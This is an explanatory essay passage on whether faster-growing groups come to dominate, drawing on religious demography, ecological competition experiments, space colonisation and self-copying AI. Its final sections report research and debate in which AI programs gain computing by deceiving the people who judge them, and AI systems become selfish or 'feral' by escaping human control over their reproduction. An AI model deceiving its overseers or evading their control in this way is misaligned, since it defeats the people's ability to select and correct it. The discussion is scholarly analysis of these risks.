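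Islam fits the growth view much better. The number of Muslims rose by 347 million in the decade, more than all other religions combined, almost entirely because Muslims are young and have more children. Very few people joined or left. Pew earlier estimated that Muslim women had about 2.9 children each in the 2010s. After accounting for child deaths, and with almost everyone raised Muslim staying Muslim, the population would grow by a factor of about 1.3 per generation.

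These surveys can miscount both people with a religion and people without one. About two thirds of people without a religion live in China, where the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask about religion. In countries that punish apostasy, some people who have stopped believing won't tell an interviewer, so retention there may be lower than it looks.

The Muslim birth rate is falling too. Of the four countries with the most Muslims, only Pakistan still has a birth rate far above replacement level. Saudi Arabia's rate has fallen to about replacement level despite decades of laws that put women under male guardians and, for a time, restrictions on contraception.

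### Do genes for larger families show up in the data?

Twin studies estimate how much genes affect family size by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genetic differences between people. In the simplest version, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation in family size for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those correlations were 0.35 and 0.20, heritability would be 0.30, which is in the middle of the range of earlier estimates and the same as Collins and Page's figure.

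Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen studied Danish twins in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (1999). They found that genes influenced fertility, but how much depended on sex and on when people were born, so an estimate from one generation may not hold for the next. Twin studies also assume that identical twins don't influence each other's family size more than fraternal twins do, which is doubtful when sisters are close.

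Studies that use DNA data avoid that assumption. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015), Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated from a sample of 6,758 British and Dutch women that common genetic variants explained 10% of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of five percentage points. The method misses rare variants, so the true figure is probably higher. With a heritability of 0.1, though, selection in Collins and Page's equation would add only a tenth of a child per generation, a third of what they assumed.

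Women with a genetic tendency to have their first child early also tended to have more children, so selection favoured early motherhood. But the average age at first birth rose over the same century.

In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues scored 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 by how many genetic variants linked to longer schooling they carried. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

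That is 0.03 standard deviations per generation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues think the full influence might be falling two or three times as fast. Even at three times the measured rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 11 generations, or more than 300 years. Meanwhile, Icelanders were spending many more years in school than their grandparents had. Genetic selection does occur in modern populations, but changes in how people live have so far easily outweighed it.

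### How Kaufmann's predictions have fared

Kaufmann's 2010 book drew on many of these groups, and some of its expectations can now be checked against events:

| Group | Expectation in the book | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Americans as a whole | More religious | Many more people without a religion |
| Mormons | 63 million by 2080, at 30% growth per decade | 14.1 million in 2010 and 16.7 million in 2020, growth of 18% |
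| Quiverfull movement (evangelicals who reject birth control) | Spread through home-schooling families | Home-schooling at 2.9% of pupils in 2007 and 2.8% in 2019 |
| Hispanic Catholics in the United States | Growth through large families and immigration | Fertility below replacement; under half of Hispanic teenagers Catholic |
| Amish and Israeli Haredim | Continued rapid growth | Continued rapid growth |

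The sociologist Rodney Stark's Mormon projection failed for the reason Hanson worries about. Mormons live among other Americans, and both groups' families have been shrinking. The church recorded 121,000 new children in 2010 and 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced the number further. Fertility in Utah, where about two thirds of people are Mormon, has fallen below replacement.

The error about Hispanic Catholics lay partly in the data. Women often have children soon after they migrate, so a single year's birth rates exaggerate how many they will eventually have. In the 1990s and 2000s those rates implied between 2.6 and 3 children per Hispanic woman, but completed families had between 2.2 and 2.6. The same problem may affect estimates for Muslim immigrants in Europe. Their share of the population is rising, but their birth rate was only 2.2 children per woman in 2005–10.

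Smaller European sects did less well than the Amish. Laestadians, a Lutheran revivalist group, had a fertility rate of 5.5 in the 1980s. The rate in Larsmö, a Finnish town where many of them live, is between 3 and 3.5. In two strongholds of Dutch Orthodox Calvinism, annual births have been flat for 30 years, while births in the Netherlands as a whole fell by about 15%. That difference is too small to suggest that Orthodox Calvinists will become a majority.

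Kaufmann's reasoning holds up better *within* religions, where strict believers now make up a larger share of those who remain. He was also looking as far ahead as 2100, and the sixteen years so far are only half a generation. Pew's 2023–24 survey of Americans found that the Christian share of the population had been roughly stable since 2019, after years of decline. If that lasts, the effect of higher religious birth rates is more likely to become visible.

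His broadest claim, that the world as a whole will become more religious, now depends mainly on sub-Saharan Africa, which the book hardly discussed. The region is devout and has the highest birth rates in the world, while the least religious countries, many of them in East Asia, have some of the lowest. Since 1980, the region's average birth rate has fallen from 6.8 children per woman to about 4.6, and no one knows whether the decline will stop above replacement level.

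### The groups that pass today

The Amish and the Haredim both have growth factors far above 1, and the Hutterites very probably do too. The growth factor for Muslims as a whole is above 1 by a much smaller margin, and their birth rate is still falling.

The Amish have the longest record of continuous growth. They have been growing for about four generations, from several thousand people in 1910, though nationwide figures on births go back only to 2000. Statistics on Haredi birth rates cover about 40 years, and surveys of people who left the community cover those born since the late 1950s, so researchers have followed it for two generations at most. The Hutterites' record is as long as the Amish record, but their family size halved during that time.

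If the rest of the American population stayed the same size and the Amish kept multiplying by 2.5 each generation, they would become the majority in a little over seven generations. They would have to sustain both their birth rate and the share of their children who stay Amish for nearly twice as long as they have so far, while growing about 800-fold.

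## Does the fastest grower win among different species, and when room runs out?

The claim that the fastest grower wins should apply better to species than to human groups, because animals can't switch species the way children leave religions and outsiders join them. If one species keeps multiplying faster than a competitor, it should eventually take over.

The fastest grower often wins while food is plentiful. Microbiologists can breed fast-growing bacteria by growing them in rich broth and repeatedly moving a few to fresh broth before the food runs out. *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016) explains that this favours whichever cells grow fastest, even if they waste food. Suppose most cells divide every 33 minutes and one in a million divides every 30. The faster strain gains more than four doublings a day on the rest, so it makes up half the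 culture in under five days.

Food usually does run short, however, and then a species with a high maximum growth rate can lose to a slower one.

### The species that can live on least

The biologist Jacques Monod described how a microbe's growth depends on its food with a curve that microbiologists still use:

growth rate = m × R ÷ (K + R)

Here R is the concentration of the scarce resource and m is the maximum growth rate. K, the half-saturation constant, is the concentration at which the species grows at half its maximum rate, so a species with a low K grows well even when there is little of the resource.

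A population also loses members. If its loss rate is d, its numbers hold steady when m × R ÷ (K + R) equals d. Solving for R gives the break-even level, which ecologists call R*:

R* = K × d ÷ (m − d)

When the resource is above this level, the population grows and eats more, which pushes the resource down. When it is below, the population shrinks and the resource recovers. A species living alone therefore brings the resource to its own R*. If two species share the resource, the one with the lower R* keeps growing until too little is left for the other. The rule is named after the ecologist David Tilman, though Tilman (1980) built on several earlier models of competition.

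Suppose the loss rate is 0.3. Species A has a maximum growth rate of 1.0 and a half-saturation constant of 10, so it needs a resource level of 10 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3. Species B has a maximum growth rate of 0.6, but its half-saturation constant is 1, so it needs a resource level of 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 1.0.

| Resource level | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
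| 12.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

In an empty habitat with plenty of food, A grows much faster and may lead for some time. Once the food level falls to 4.3, A stops growing, but B keeps growing and lowers the food level to 1.0. At that level, A's loss rate exceeds its growth rate by 0.21, so its population halves about every 3.3 units of time.

*Competition*, a textbook chapter on theoretical ecology, gives the same rule as K ÷ (R₀ − 1), where R₀ is the number of offspring an individual would produce in its lifetime with unlimited food. That number is 3.3 for A and 2 for B, so A loses even though its members could have more offspring.

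This is consistent with the replicator equation, because B grows faster at the food level that competition produces. But someone who measures growth only when food is plentiful can predict the wrong winner. The ranking also depends on the loss rate. Above about 0.56, A has the lower break-even level and wins, because heavy losses keep the population small and food plentiful.

The closest parallel among human groups is the world Malthus described, where the food supply limits population. A group whose members were willing to marry and raise children on a lower income could keep growing after its neighbours had stopped, even if its families were smaller when food was plentiful.

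### Testing the rule with bacteria

Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested the rule in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition* (1980). They used a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh nutrients at a steady rate while old liquid flows out. The outflow carries away some of the cells and so sets the loss rate. Their bacteria couldn't make the amino acid tryptophan, so the supply of tryptophan limited their growth.

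They first grew each strain alone to measure its maximum growth rate and half-saturation constant, then calculated its break-even level and predicted what would happen when they put two strains together. They ran three contests, and each prediction was correct:

| Contest | Maximum growth per hour | Half-saturation (micrograms per litre) | Break-even level (micrograms per litre) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
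| *E. coli* against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.81 against 0.91 | 3.0 against 310 | 0.24 against 21.9 | *E. coli* won |
| *E. coli* resistant to nalidixic acid against a sensitive strain | 0.68 against 0.96 | 1.6 for both | 0.20 against 0.14 | Sensitive strain won |
| The same two strains, with some nalidixic acid added | 0.68 for both | 1.6 for both | 0.20 for both | Both persisted |

In the first contest, the species with the higher maximum growth rate lost because it needed about 90 times as much tryptophan to keep its population steady. In the second, the faster-growing strain won because the two strains had the same half-saturation constant. In the third, Hansen and Hubbell added just enough of the antibiotic nalidixic acid to remove the sensitive strain's advantage.

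*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports a similar test with two diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*, which are algae that need silicate. From the species' growth curves, the researchers correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. At exactly 20°C, where their measured silicate needs didn't differ significantly, *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. A few degrees of warming can therefore change which species wins, even if neither species changes.

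### When good and bad generations alternate

These experiments kept conditions steady, but most environments vary. A type might multiply by 3 in a good generation and by 0.3 in a bad one, with both equally likely. Its average factor is 1.65, compared with 1.1 for a competitor that grows at the same rate every generation. But after one good generation and one bad one, its population is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 times its original size. Long-run growth depends on the *geometric mean* of the factors, which here is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. Over many generations, the variable type therefore shrinks by an average of about 5% per generation, while its competitor grows by 10%.

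The average of 1.65 determines the variable population's expected size, which after 20 generations is about 22,000 times its starting size. Most of this comes from rare runs of luck. With ten good generations and ten bad ones, the variable population ends up at 35% of its starting size, while the steady one grows 6.7-fold. The variable population is ahead in about a quarter of cases after 20 generations and in only about 4% after 200.

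A species can reduce this risk by not exposing all its members to the same conditions. Many desert plants leave part of their seed dormant in the soil each year. If half of the variable type stayed dormant and survived, its factors would be 2 and 0.65, with a geometric mean of 1.14, so it would outgrow the steady type. Living in several places also helps. If the variable type's offspring spread evenly over two places where good and bad generations occurred independently, its geometric mean would be about 1.25.

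A human community that lives in one country has no such protection against a war or persecution there, so its growth rate in peaceful decades may be much higher than its long-run rate.

### Why slower species are still here

Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, and an elephant is pregnant for about 22 months, but bacteria haven't replaced elephants. They mostly live on different things, and some bacteria live in elephants' guts. One species can displace another through competition only if both need something that is in short supply.

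Even microbes that live in the same water often coexist. Reeves and colleagues (2004) note that in both theory and experiment, at most one competitor survives when microbes compete for a single nutrient in a well-stirred chemostat, but in nature many kinds of phytoplankton share large bodies of water.

Species can coexist if different nutrients limit them. Suppose species C needs at least 1 unit of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus to break even, while species D needs 4 of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus. Both can persist with each nutrient at 4 units, where phosphorus limits C and nitrogen limits D. This balance is stable if each species uses relatively more of the nutrient that limits it. When that holds, an increase in C depletes phosphorus, which hurts C more than D, so C declines again. The supply of each nutrient affects how common each species is.

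Two species may also need each other. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga or bacterium that feeds it by photosynthesis. In a simple model, each gram of alga supports 0.04 grams of new fungus per year, and each gram of fungus supports 0.01 grams of new alga. The fungus grows quickly while it is scarce, but slows as it becomes more common because each gram has less alga to feed it. The mix settles at twice as much fungus as alga, and both then grow at 2% a year. If the fungus became four times as good at using what the alga makes, the mix would settle at four times as much fungus as alga, and both would grow at 4%. An improvement in one partner gives it a larger share but also speeds up the other's growth.

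Whether such partnerships evolve can depend on chance. Meijer, van Dijk and Hogeweg (2020), in *Contingent evolution of alternative metabolic network topologies determines whether cross-feeding evolves*, simulated communities of digital organisms that started out identical and lived on a single resource. In some communities, one self-sufficient lineage took over. In others, several lineages came to depend on building blocks they obtained from each other, and they coexisted stably. The difference came from chance events during the simulation.

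A species that depends on another can also be numerous without having much influence. More than 25 billion chickens are alive today, about three for every person, because people breed them. People also decide what most chickens eat, how long they live and which ones reproduce.

### Fast and wasteful against slow and efficient

A species can grow faster by using its food less efficiently. Cells store energy from sugar in a molecule called ATP, which they can make by fermentation or respiration. Fermentation is fast but leaves much of the energy in the waste products. Respiration gets far more ATP from each sugar molecule but requires more protein to produce energy at the same rate. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues describe evidence from *E. coli* that when sugar is plentiful, a cell can grow faster by fermenting and using the protein it saves for growth.

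Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, used simulations and biochemical evidence to examine the dilemma this creates. If cells share a pool of sugar, a fast, wasteful cell gains because it gets a larger share before the sugar runs out. The population would produce more cells if they all used the sugar efficiently, but an efficient cell leaves sugar for its wasteful neighbours. The researchers argue that efficiency can evolve if cells live in separate places, because the sugar a cell saves then mostly feeds its own descendants.

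Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, tested this with the cheesemaking bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*. They put single cells in tiny water droplets surrounded by oil, so that each cell's descendants had their own supply of sugar. Once the bacteria had grown, they mixed the droplets' contents and repeated the process with new droplets. Over many rounds, this favoured strains that produced more cell material from the same amount of sugar. These strains tended to grow more slowly, and many of their mutations affected how they took up sugar.

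In the droplets, a strain that makes more cells from the same sugar can gain share even if it grows more slowly. According to *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, normal *L. lactis* makes 2 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose when sugar is plentiful, while a slower mutant makes 3. If the number of cells is proportional to ATP, a droplet that starts with a mutant ends up with 1.5 times as many cells as one that starts with a normal cell. A mutant that starts as 1% of the population then reaches half in about 11 rounds.

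If both types share one flask, and normal cells divide five times before the sugar runs out while mutants divide four times, the ratio of mutants to normal cells halves each round. Even if mutants start at 99%, they are a minority after seven rounds. The faster-growing normal cells therefore win in the flask, even though the same mutants beat them in droplets.

Separation doesn't always produce this result. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, grew *E. coli* in millions of droplets and expected the bacteria to become less wasteful. The bacteria still released as much acetate, a waste product, as before. They produced more cells when they later consumed the acetate, but only because the cells had become smaller. Selection for more cells had favoured smaller cells rather than more efficient use of sugar.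 In baker's yeast, however, Govindaraju (2025) found that mutants from droplet cultures produced both more cells and more total cell material from glucose.

Fast and efficient types can also coexist. *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast* reports that when two such strains competed, either one drove out the other or both survived, depending on how the environment varied in space and time. The review *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that seasonal changes in the food supply can be enough to keep both types alive, and that some studies have found no trade-off between speed and efficiency.

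Property rights can let people keep rivals away from what they save, much as the droplets did for bacteria. A fishing village that controls its own bay benefits from leaving fish to breed, but in open waters its rivals may catch the fish it spared. So whether thrift or rapid growth wins may depend on who can keep others out.

### Speed at an expanding edge

Empty territory instead favours those that get there first. In 1935 scientists released cane toads in Queensland, Australia, to eat beetles in the sugar-cane fields, and the toads spread across the north of the country. Ben Phillips, Richard Shine and colleagues reported in 2006 that the toads' front had advanced about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s but was now advancing more than 50. The first toads to reach a new site also had longer legs than those that came later.

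Phillips and colleagues bred toads from the front and from long-settled areas and tracked their offspring. In 2010 they reported that the offspring of toads from the front travelled further, which suggests that the difference is partly genetic and not due only to any extra food or open ground at the front.

Fast toads gather at the front because slow ones can't keep up, so they mate mainly with each other. This can make the front advance faster even if speed doesn't help a toad have more young. Speed may even reduce the number of young, since the same group later found that females at the front bred less often than females in older populations. The toads that colonize new land therefore aren't necessarily the ones with the most offspring per year.

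In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applies the same reasoning to space. In his model, colonists launch "seeds" that land at "oases", such as star systems, and build colonies that send out more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Colonists with different preferences can choose how long to stay, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how well to protect them from dust and radiation.

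The number of successful new colonies per old colony at the front is

surviving seeds = resources available ÷ (cost per seed × launches needed for one to survive)

Suppose each colony at the front produces two surviving colonies on average. Some colonists could then launch earlier, with fewer resources, or aim further away, and still replace themselves while moving ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until each front colony produces only one surviving colony on average. Any further gain in speed would then make the front colonists die out. A front colony might launch a million seeds and have one survive, so it uses almost everything it produces to stay at the front.

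This makes sturdy seeds very valuable. If the risk per light year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives, halving the risk raises survival to one in a million, and halving it again, to one in a thousand. Colonists at the front would give up a great deal for such an improvement.

Colonists can expand fast without leaving home as early as possible. If the risk per light year is constant, Hanson finds that colonists at the front wait until growth at their oasis starts to slow, because waiting a little longer while growth is speeding up lets them send many more seeds. If the first colonists from Earth had the same preferences, they wouldn't leave the solar system until long-run economic growth stopped accelerating.

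Most settled space would eventually be far behind the front. Colonists there could stay and build lasting civilisations, but Hanson expects those who keep their ancestors' preferences to try to catch up with the front instead, leaving behind any resources that could support only slow growth.

Coordination could prevent this. On a mailing list where Hanson discussed the paper in 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that large regions might control their own colonists, so that only the borders between regions would face pressure to race. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, though he said it would take a model to know. Enforcing rules in space is also difficult. Hanson estimated that if rules slowed the main wave and a few colonists slipped ahead, the resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote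 that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

The number of stops colonists make also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. If each probe travelled much farther, a civilisation could cover the same distance in a few generations, and its original values would have less time to change. Hanson also says his analysis may be weakest on slower waves, whose colonists might use the resources the first wave left behind.

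### How much room the speed of light allows

Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, and 0.79³ is about 0.49.

The same geometry limits how fast any population can grow. Nothing travels faster than light, so a group that left one place *t* years ago can't have settled anything more than *t* light years away. The volume within its reach is at most

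4/3 × π × t³ cubic light years

If each cubic light year can support only a limited number of people, the largest possible population grows with the cube of time. In percentage terms this limit rises by about 3 ÷ t a year, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. (In practice it would often rise more slowly. The Milky Way is a disc only about a thousand light years thick, so once settlers have filled its thickness they can spread only outwards.)

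Exponential growth passes any such limit surprisingly soon. Eight billion people increasing by 1% a year would number about 10⁵³ after 10,000 years. If they divided the mass of our galaxy's hundred billion or more stars equally, each person would get at most a few billionths of a gram. The percentage growth rates of two populations therefore cannot keep differing once both have filled the space they can reach.

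Birth rates would still decide how quickly settlers fill a new star system. Suppose 1,000 people arrive in a system that can support 10¹⁵. At 1% growth a year they fill it in about 2,800 years, and at 2% in about 1,400. Doubling the growth rate doesn't change the final population, and the 1,400-year difference is small compared with the roughly one million years it takes to cross the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light.

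The order of arrival can matter for much longer. Suppose two groups leave the same star at the same speed, one a thousand years after the other, and each keeps whatever it reaches first and can defend. The later group never catches up, so it has nowhere to expand, even if it could multiply ten times as fast. The head start matters less if the groups have agreed to divide the sky in half. After the later group has travelled for 1,000 years, its volume is an eighth of the other's, but after 10,000 years it is three quarters.

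A group that spreads through space faster has a more lasting advantage. If nobody has divided space into territories, it can spread around a slower neighbour and enclose it. After that, only the faster group's territory keeps growing. The enclosed group could have larger families and still end up with a tiny share of the total population.

Each full star system behind the front resembles a chemostat, with a fixed supply of energy and no empty land. If its residents compete freely, Tilman's rule favours those who can support themselves and their children on the least energy.

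## What changes when minds can be copied and redesigned?

People and animals multiply slowly, and their offspring only partly resemble them. Anyone with a program and enough hardware, by contrast, can quickly make exact copies of it. A program whose copies doubled once a day would go from one copy to more than eight billion in 33 days, while the Amish population takes about 20 years to double once.

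Copying therefore provides fast multiplication and exact inheritance, which the growth argument needs but human groups often lack. A group with 1% more successors per generation needs 462 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That takes 13,900 years for people, but only 15 months if a generation lasts a day. Retention is not a problem at the moment of copying, because the copy starts with everything the original knew and wanted.

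Redesign has the opposite effect, because a successor need not resemble its ancestor. A program might multiply quickly because it does its job well, then design a successor with different goals. Its lineage may keep growing, but the original goals don't spread with it. The simple growth argument describes only Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of evolution in AI from a Lamarckian kind, in which new systems inherit what earlier ones learned, and an agent-directed kind, in which the systems themselves decide where to search for improvements.

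### A branching tree of programs

Kenneth Harris, of University College London, built his 2026 model for programs that design their own successors. It starts with a single program. In each generation, every running program proposes successors, with probabilities that depend only on its own code. Humans then decide how much computing to give those successors, and Harris calls this amount the parent's fitness. The rule for one generation is

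amount of a new program = amount of its parent × parent's fitness × chance that the parent proposes it

If humans give a program a fitness of 2, and it proposes design X three quarters of the time and design Y one quarter of the time, one unit of the program becomes 1.5 units of X and 0.5 units of Y.

Humans can refuse to run a successor that a program proposes, but they can't choose what it proposes. They might set a program's fitness by measuring how well it does some job, or by talking to it and judging for themselves.

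Harris treats the possible programs as a tree that keeps branching and never loops back, because so many programs could exist. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory is about 2.4 trillion digits long, so a lineage that keeps redesigning itself will almost never return to an earlier design. In human groups, by contrast, a believer's descendants can leave a church and come back, and this switching pulls groups towards stable shares of the population. If programs never return to earlier designs, nothing keeps their mix stable.

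### Why good designers can beat fit programs

Harris's first result is that a program's own fitness doesn't determine its long-run success. A measure he calls the *lineage exponent* does. Take all of a program's descendants after *s* generations, and count how many units of computing they use for each unit the program started with. Then

lineage exponent = limit, as *s* grows, of (size of lineage after *s* generations)^(1/s)

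This equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the descendants' average fitness.

Suppose programs A and B start with equal computing power. A is excellent at the tests humans set, so its fitness is 3, but it is a poor designer, so all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. B's own fitness is only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.3.

| Generations | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share |
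|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 39% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 60% |
| 20 | 18 | 146 | 89% |
| 30 | 48 | 2,015 | 98% |

A's lineage exponent is 1.1 and B's is 1.3. Harris proves that whenever one lineage has a higher exponent than everything else put together, its share tends to 1, however far behind it falls at first. (This assumes that the exponents exist. If a lineage's growth keeps swinging between fast and slow over ever longer periods, it may never settle on one.)

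A lineage can grow despite many bad designs if each generation also includes good ones, unlike the population that shrank when good and bad generations alternated. If half the designs in every generation have a fitness of 3 and the other half 0.3, the lineage multiplies by 1.65 each generation.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Harris gives the example of a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one better than itself and one worse. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 or 0.5. The next step raises or lowers fitness by 0.25, the one after that by 0.125, and so on. A lineage that improves at every step approaches a fitness of 2, while one whose first step is downward can never get above 1. Every lineage with a downward step eventually shrinks to a negligible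 share of the population.

Equal exponents don't guarantee equal success. If one lineage always has a fitness of 1 and another's fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, both have an exponent of 1. But after 99 generations the second lineage is a hundredth of its starting size.

### When fitness falls and when it rises

The version of Fisher's theorem in which offspring always match their parents says that average fitness can't fall. With redesign, there is a second term:

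change in average fitness = variance ÷ average + average change from parent to successor

In the example used for Fisher's theorem, selection alone raises average fitness from 2 to 2.5. If successors are on average 0.6 less fit than their parents, average fitness falls to 1.9.

The basic model allows fitness to fall every generation. In Harris's simplest case, each program proposes only one successor, so there are no alternatives to select from. If every successor has half its parent's fitness, average fitness falls towards zero. A capable program might design a less fit successor because a temporary decline could be necessary for a later improvement.

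Harris then asks what would rule out such a decline. One possibility is that every program has at least a fixed chance of proposing a successor as fit as itself. This condition doesn't guarantee much. With a 10% chance and a highest reachable fitness of 2, the long-run growth factor could be as low as 0.2, and average fitness could go up and down forever.

A stronger condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance of proposing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach.

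To illustrate the proof, suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and the chance of a locked copy is 10%. Locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation and never turn into anything else. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9, and unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so the rest multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The locked programs therefore take over, and the same argument works for 1.99 or any other value below 2.

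In the end, almost every running program in Harris's model is a locked copy. Types then breed true and the fittest type wins, as the growth argument assumes from the start. But this happens only because Harris assumes that every program sometimes stops redesigning itself, however good it is at doing so.

The result doesn't hold if fitness has no upper limit. A new program could be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. With the same 10% chance of locking, average fitness could grow without limit even if nearly 90% of programs were failures at any given time.

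### What humans might select by mistake

These results concern how much computing humans give to programs, which may differ from how much good the programs do. Harris considers a case where a program's fitness is the sum of what it gets from real capability and what it gets from deceiving the people who judge it. Suppose capability can get a program up to 5 units of computing and deception up to 1. If programs pass on the two traits independently, the highest reachable fitness is 6. A population that converges to 6 must have as much of both traits as possible, so the judges end up selecting for deception along with capability.

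He provisionally suggests basing fitness on objective tests rather than human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour fooling people. High average fitness also offers little protection if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because the proportion of bad programs may approach zero without reaching it.

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or change their strategy in response to rivals or humans. They also can't merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, which engineers do all the time. Humans control the computing power throughout, so the model doesn't cover programs that obtain their own.

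### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems even if nobody wanted them. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He expects AI systems to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more successors than others, and successors resemble their parents. Companies and armies will adopt whatever works best, and a system that breaks the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never does. AI generations could also be very short, so many rounds of selection could happen within one human lifetime.

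In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, and it has produced docile animals such as spaniels. A dog that attacks people is likely to leave fewer puppies, because its owners kill it or stop it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition, AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

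They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. What spreads depends on what the breeders want. This matters for the growth view because the number of copies of a domesticated system mostly measures demand for it. Like the world's 25 billion chickens, such a system could be extremely common but have little influence.

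Engineers can also replace a whole AI system at once, while natural selection mostly works through small variations. Companies borrow ideas from each other, especially when some publish their models. Boudry and Friederich think selection has less influence when improvements spread between lineages like this. Harris's tree leaves out such borrowing, so a program in his model can't catch up with a rival by copying its best features.

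Hendrycks would presumably reply to the comparison with dogs that breeders under enough pressure stop being careful. Boudry and Friederich point to flying and nuclear power, which both became safer despite economic competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than a reactor and its makers often can't explain its behavior. But selective breeding doesn't require that kind of understanding, since early farmers chose which animals to breed without knowing about DNA.

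Their answer to the problem of deception is less convincing. They say that an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. They also doubt that deception could build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's example avoids the circularity because his programs don't need a selfish motive to begin with. Deception increases because the people handing out computing unknowingly reward it. Over many generations those people might notice and stop, but Harris's model can't test this because his judges never learn.

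Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selfish ones would probably win. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance.

Another argument, which doesn't depend on selection, is that almost any goal gives a planner some reason to keep operating and gather resources, much as Christiano expects of people who care about the far future. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

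Boudry has had a similar dispute with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who he says overstated how close we are to dangerous AI evolution, though he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, praise the three researchers' distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. But they want regulators to have measurable thresholds for telling when an AI system has become able to evolve.

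### Competition between copies of people

Digital minds could also be copied from people. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of working computer copies of human brains, which Hanson calls "ems" and Bostrom calls uploads. An em could do a person's job, and its owner could copy it along with all its training.

In Hanson's economy, copying drives wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. If an em lawyer earned much more than that, somebody could profit by making another one, and copying would continue until the profit disappeared. The result resembles Malthus's model, in which population grows until wages cover only subsistence, except that ems need hardware instead of food.

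Copying would also make selection among people much harsher. Today the second-best lawyer in a city has plenty of clients, because the best one can't serve everybody. If firms could copy the best lawyer as often as they liked, few would hire a copy of anyone else. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of very few people, perhaps fewer than a thousand.

Getting into that group would take a willingness to be copied as well as talent. A brilliant lawyer who refuses to be copied leaves one em at most, while a slightly less able one who doesn't mind could leave millions. Selection would favour people who accept copying, long hours and low pay. These preferences would spread in a few years, since every copy would have them from the start.

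Copied minds could be numerous without having much power. Hanson expects ordinary humans to be a small minority who no longer earn wages but live on investments, because they owned the capital when the economy of ems (emulated human minds) began. It is less clear how long they could keep that capital, since ems would vastly outnumber them and might think much faster, and humans would depend on ems to enforce their property rights.

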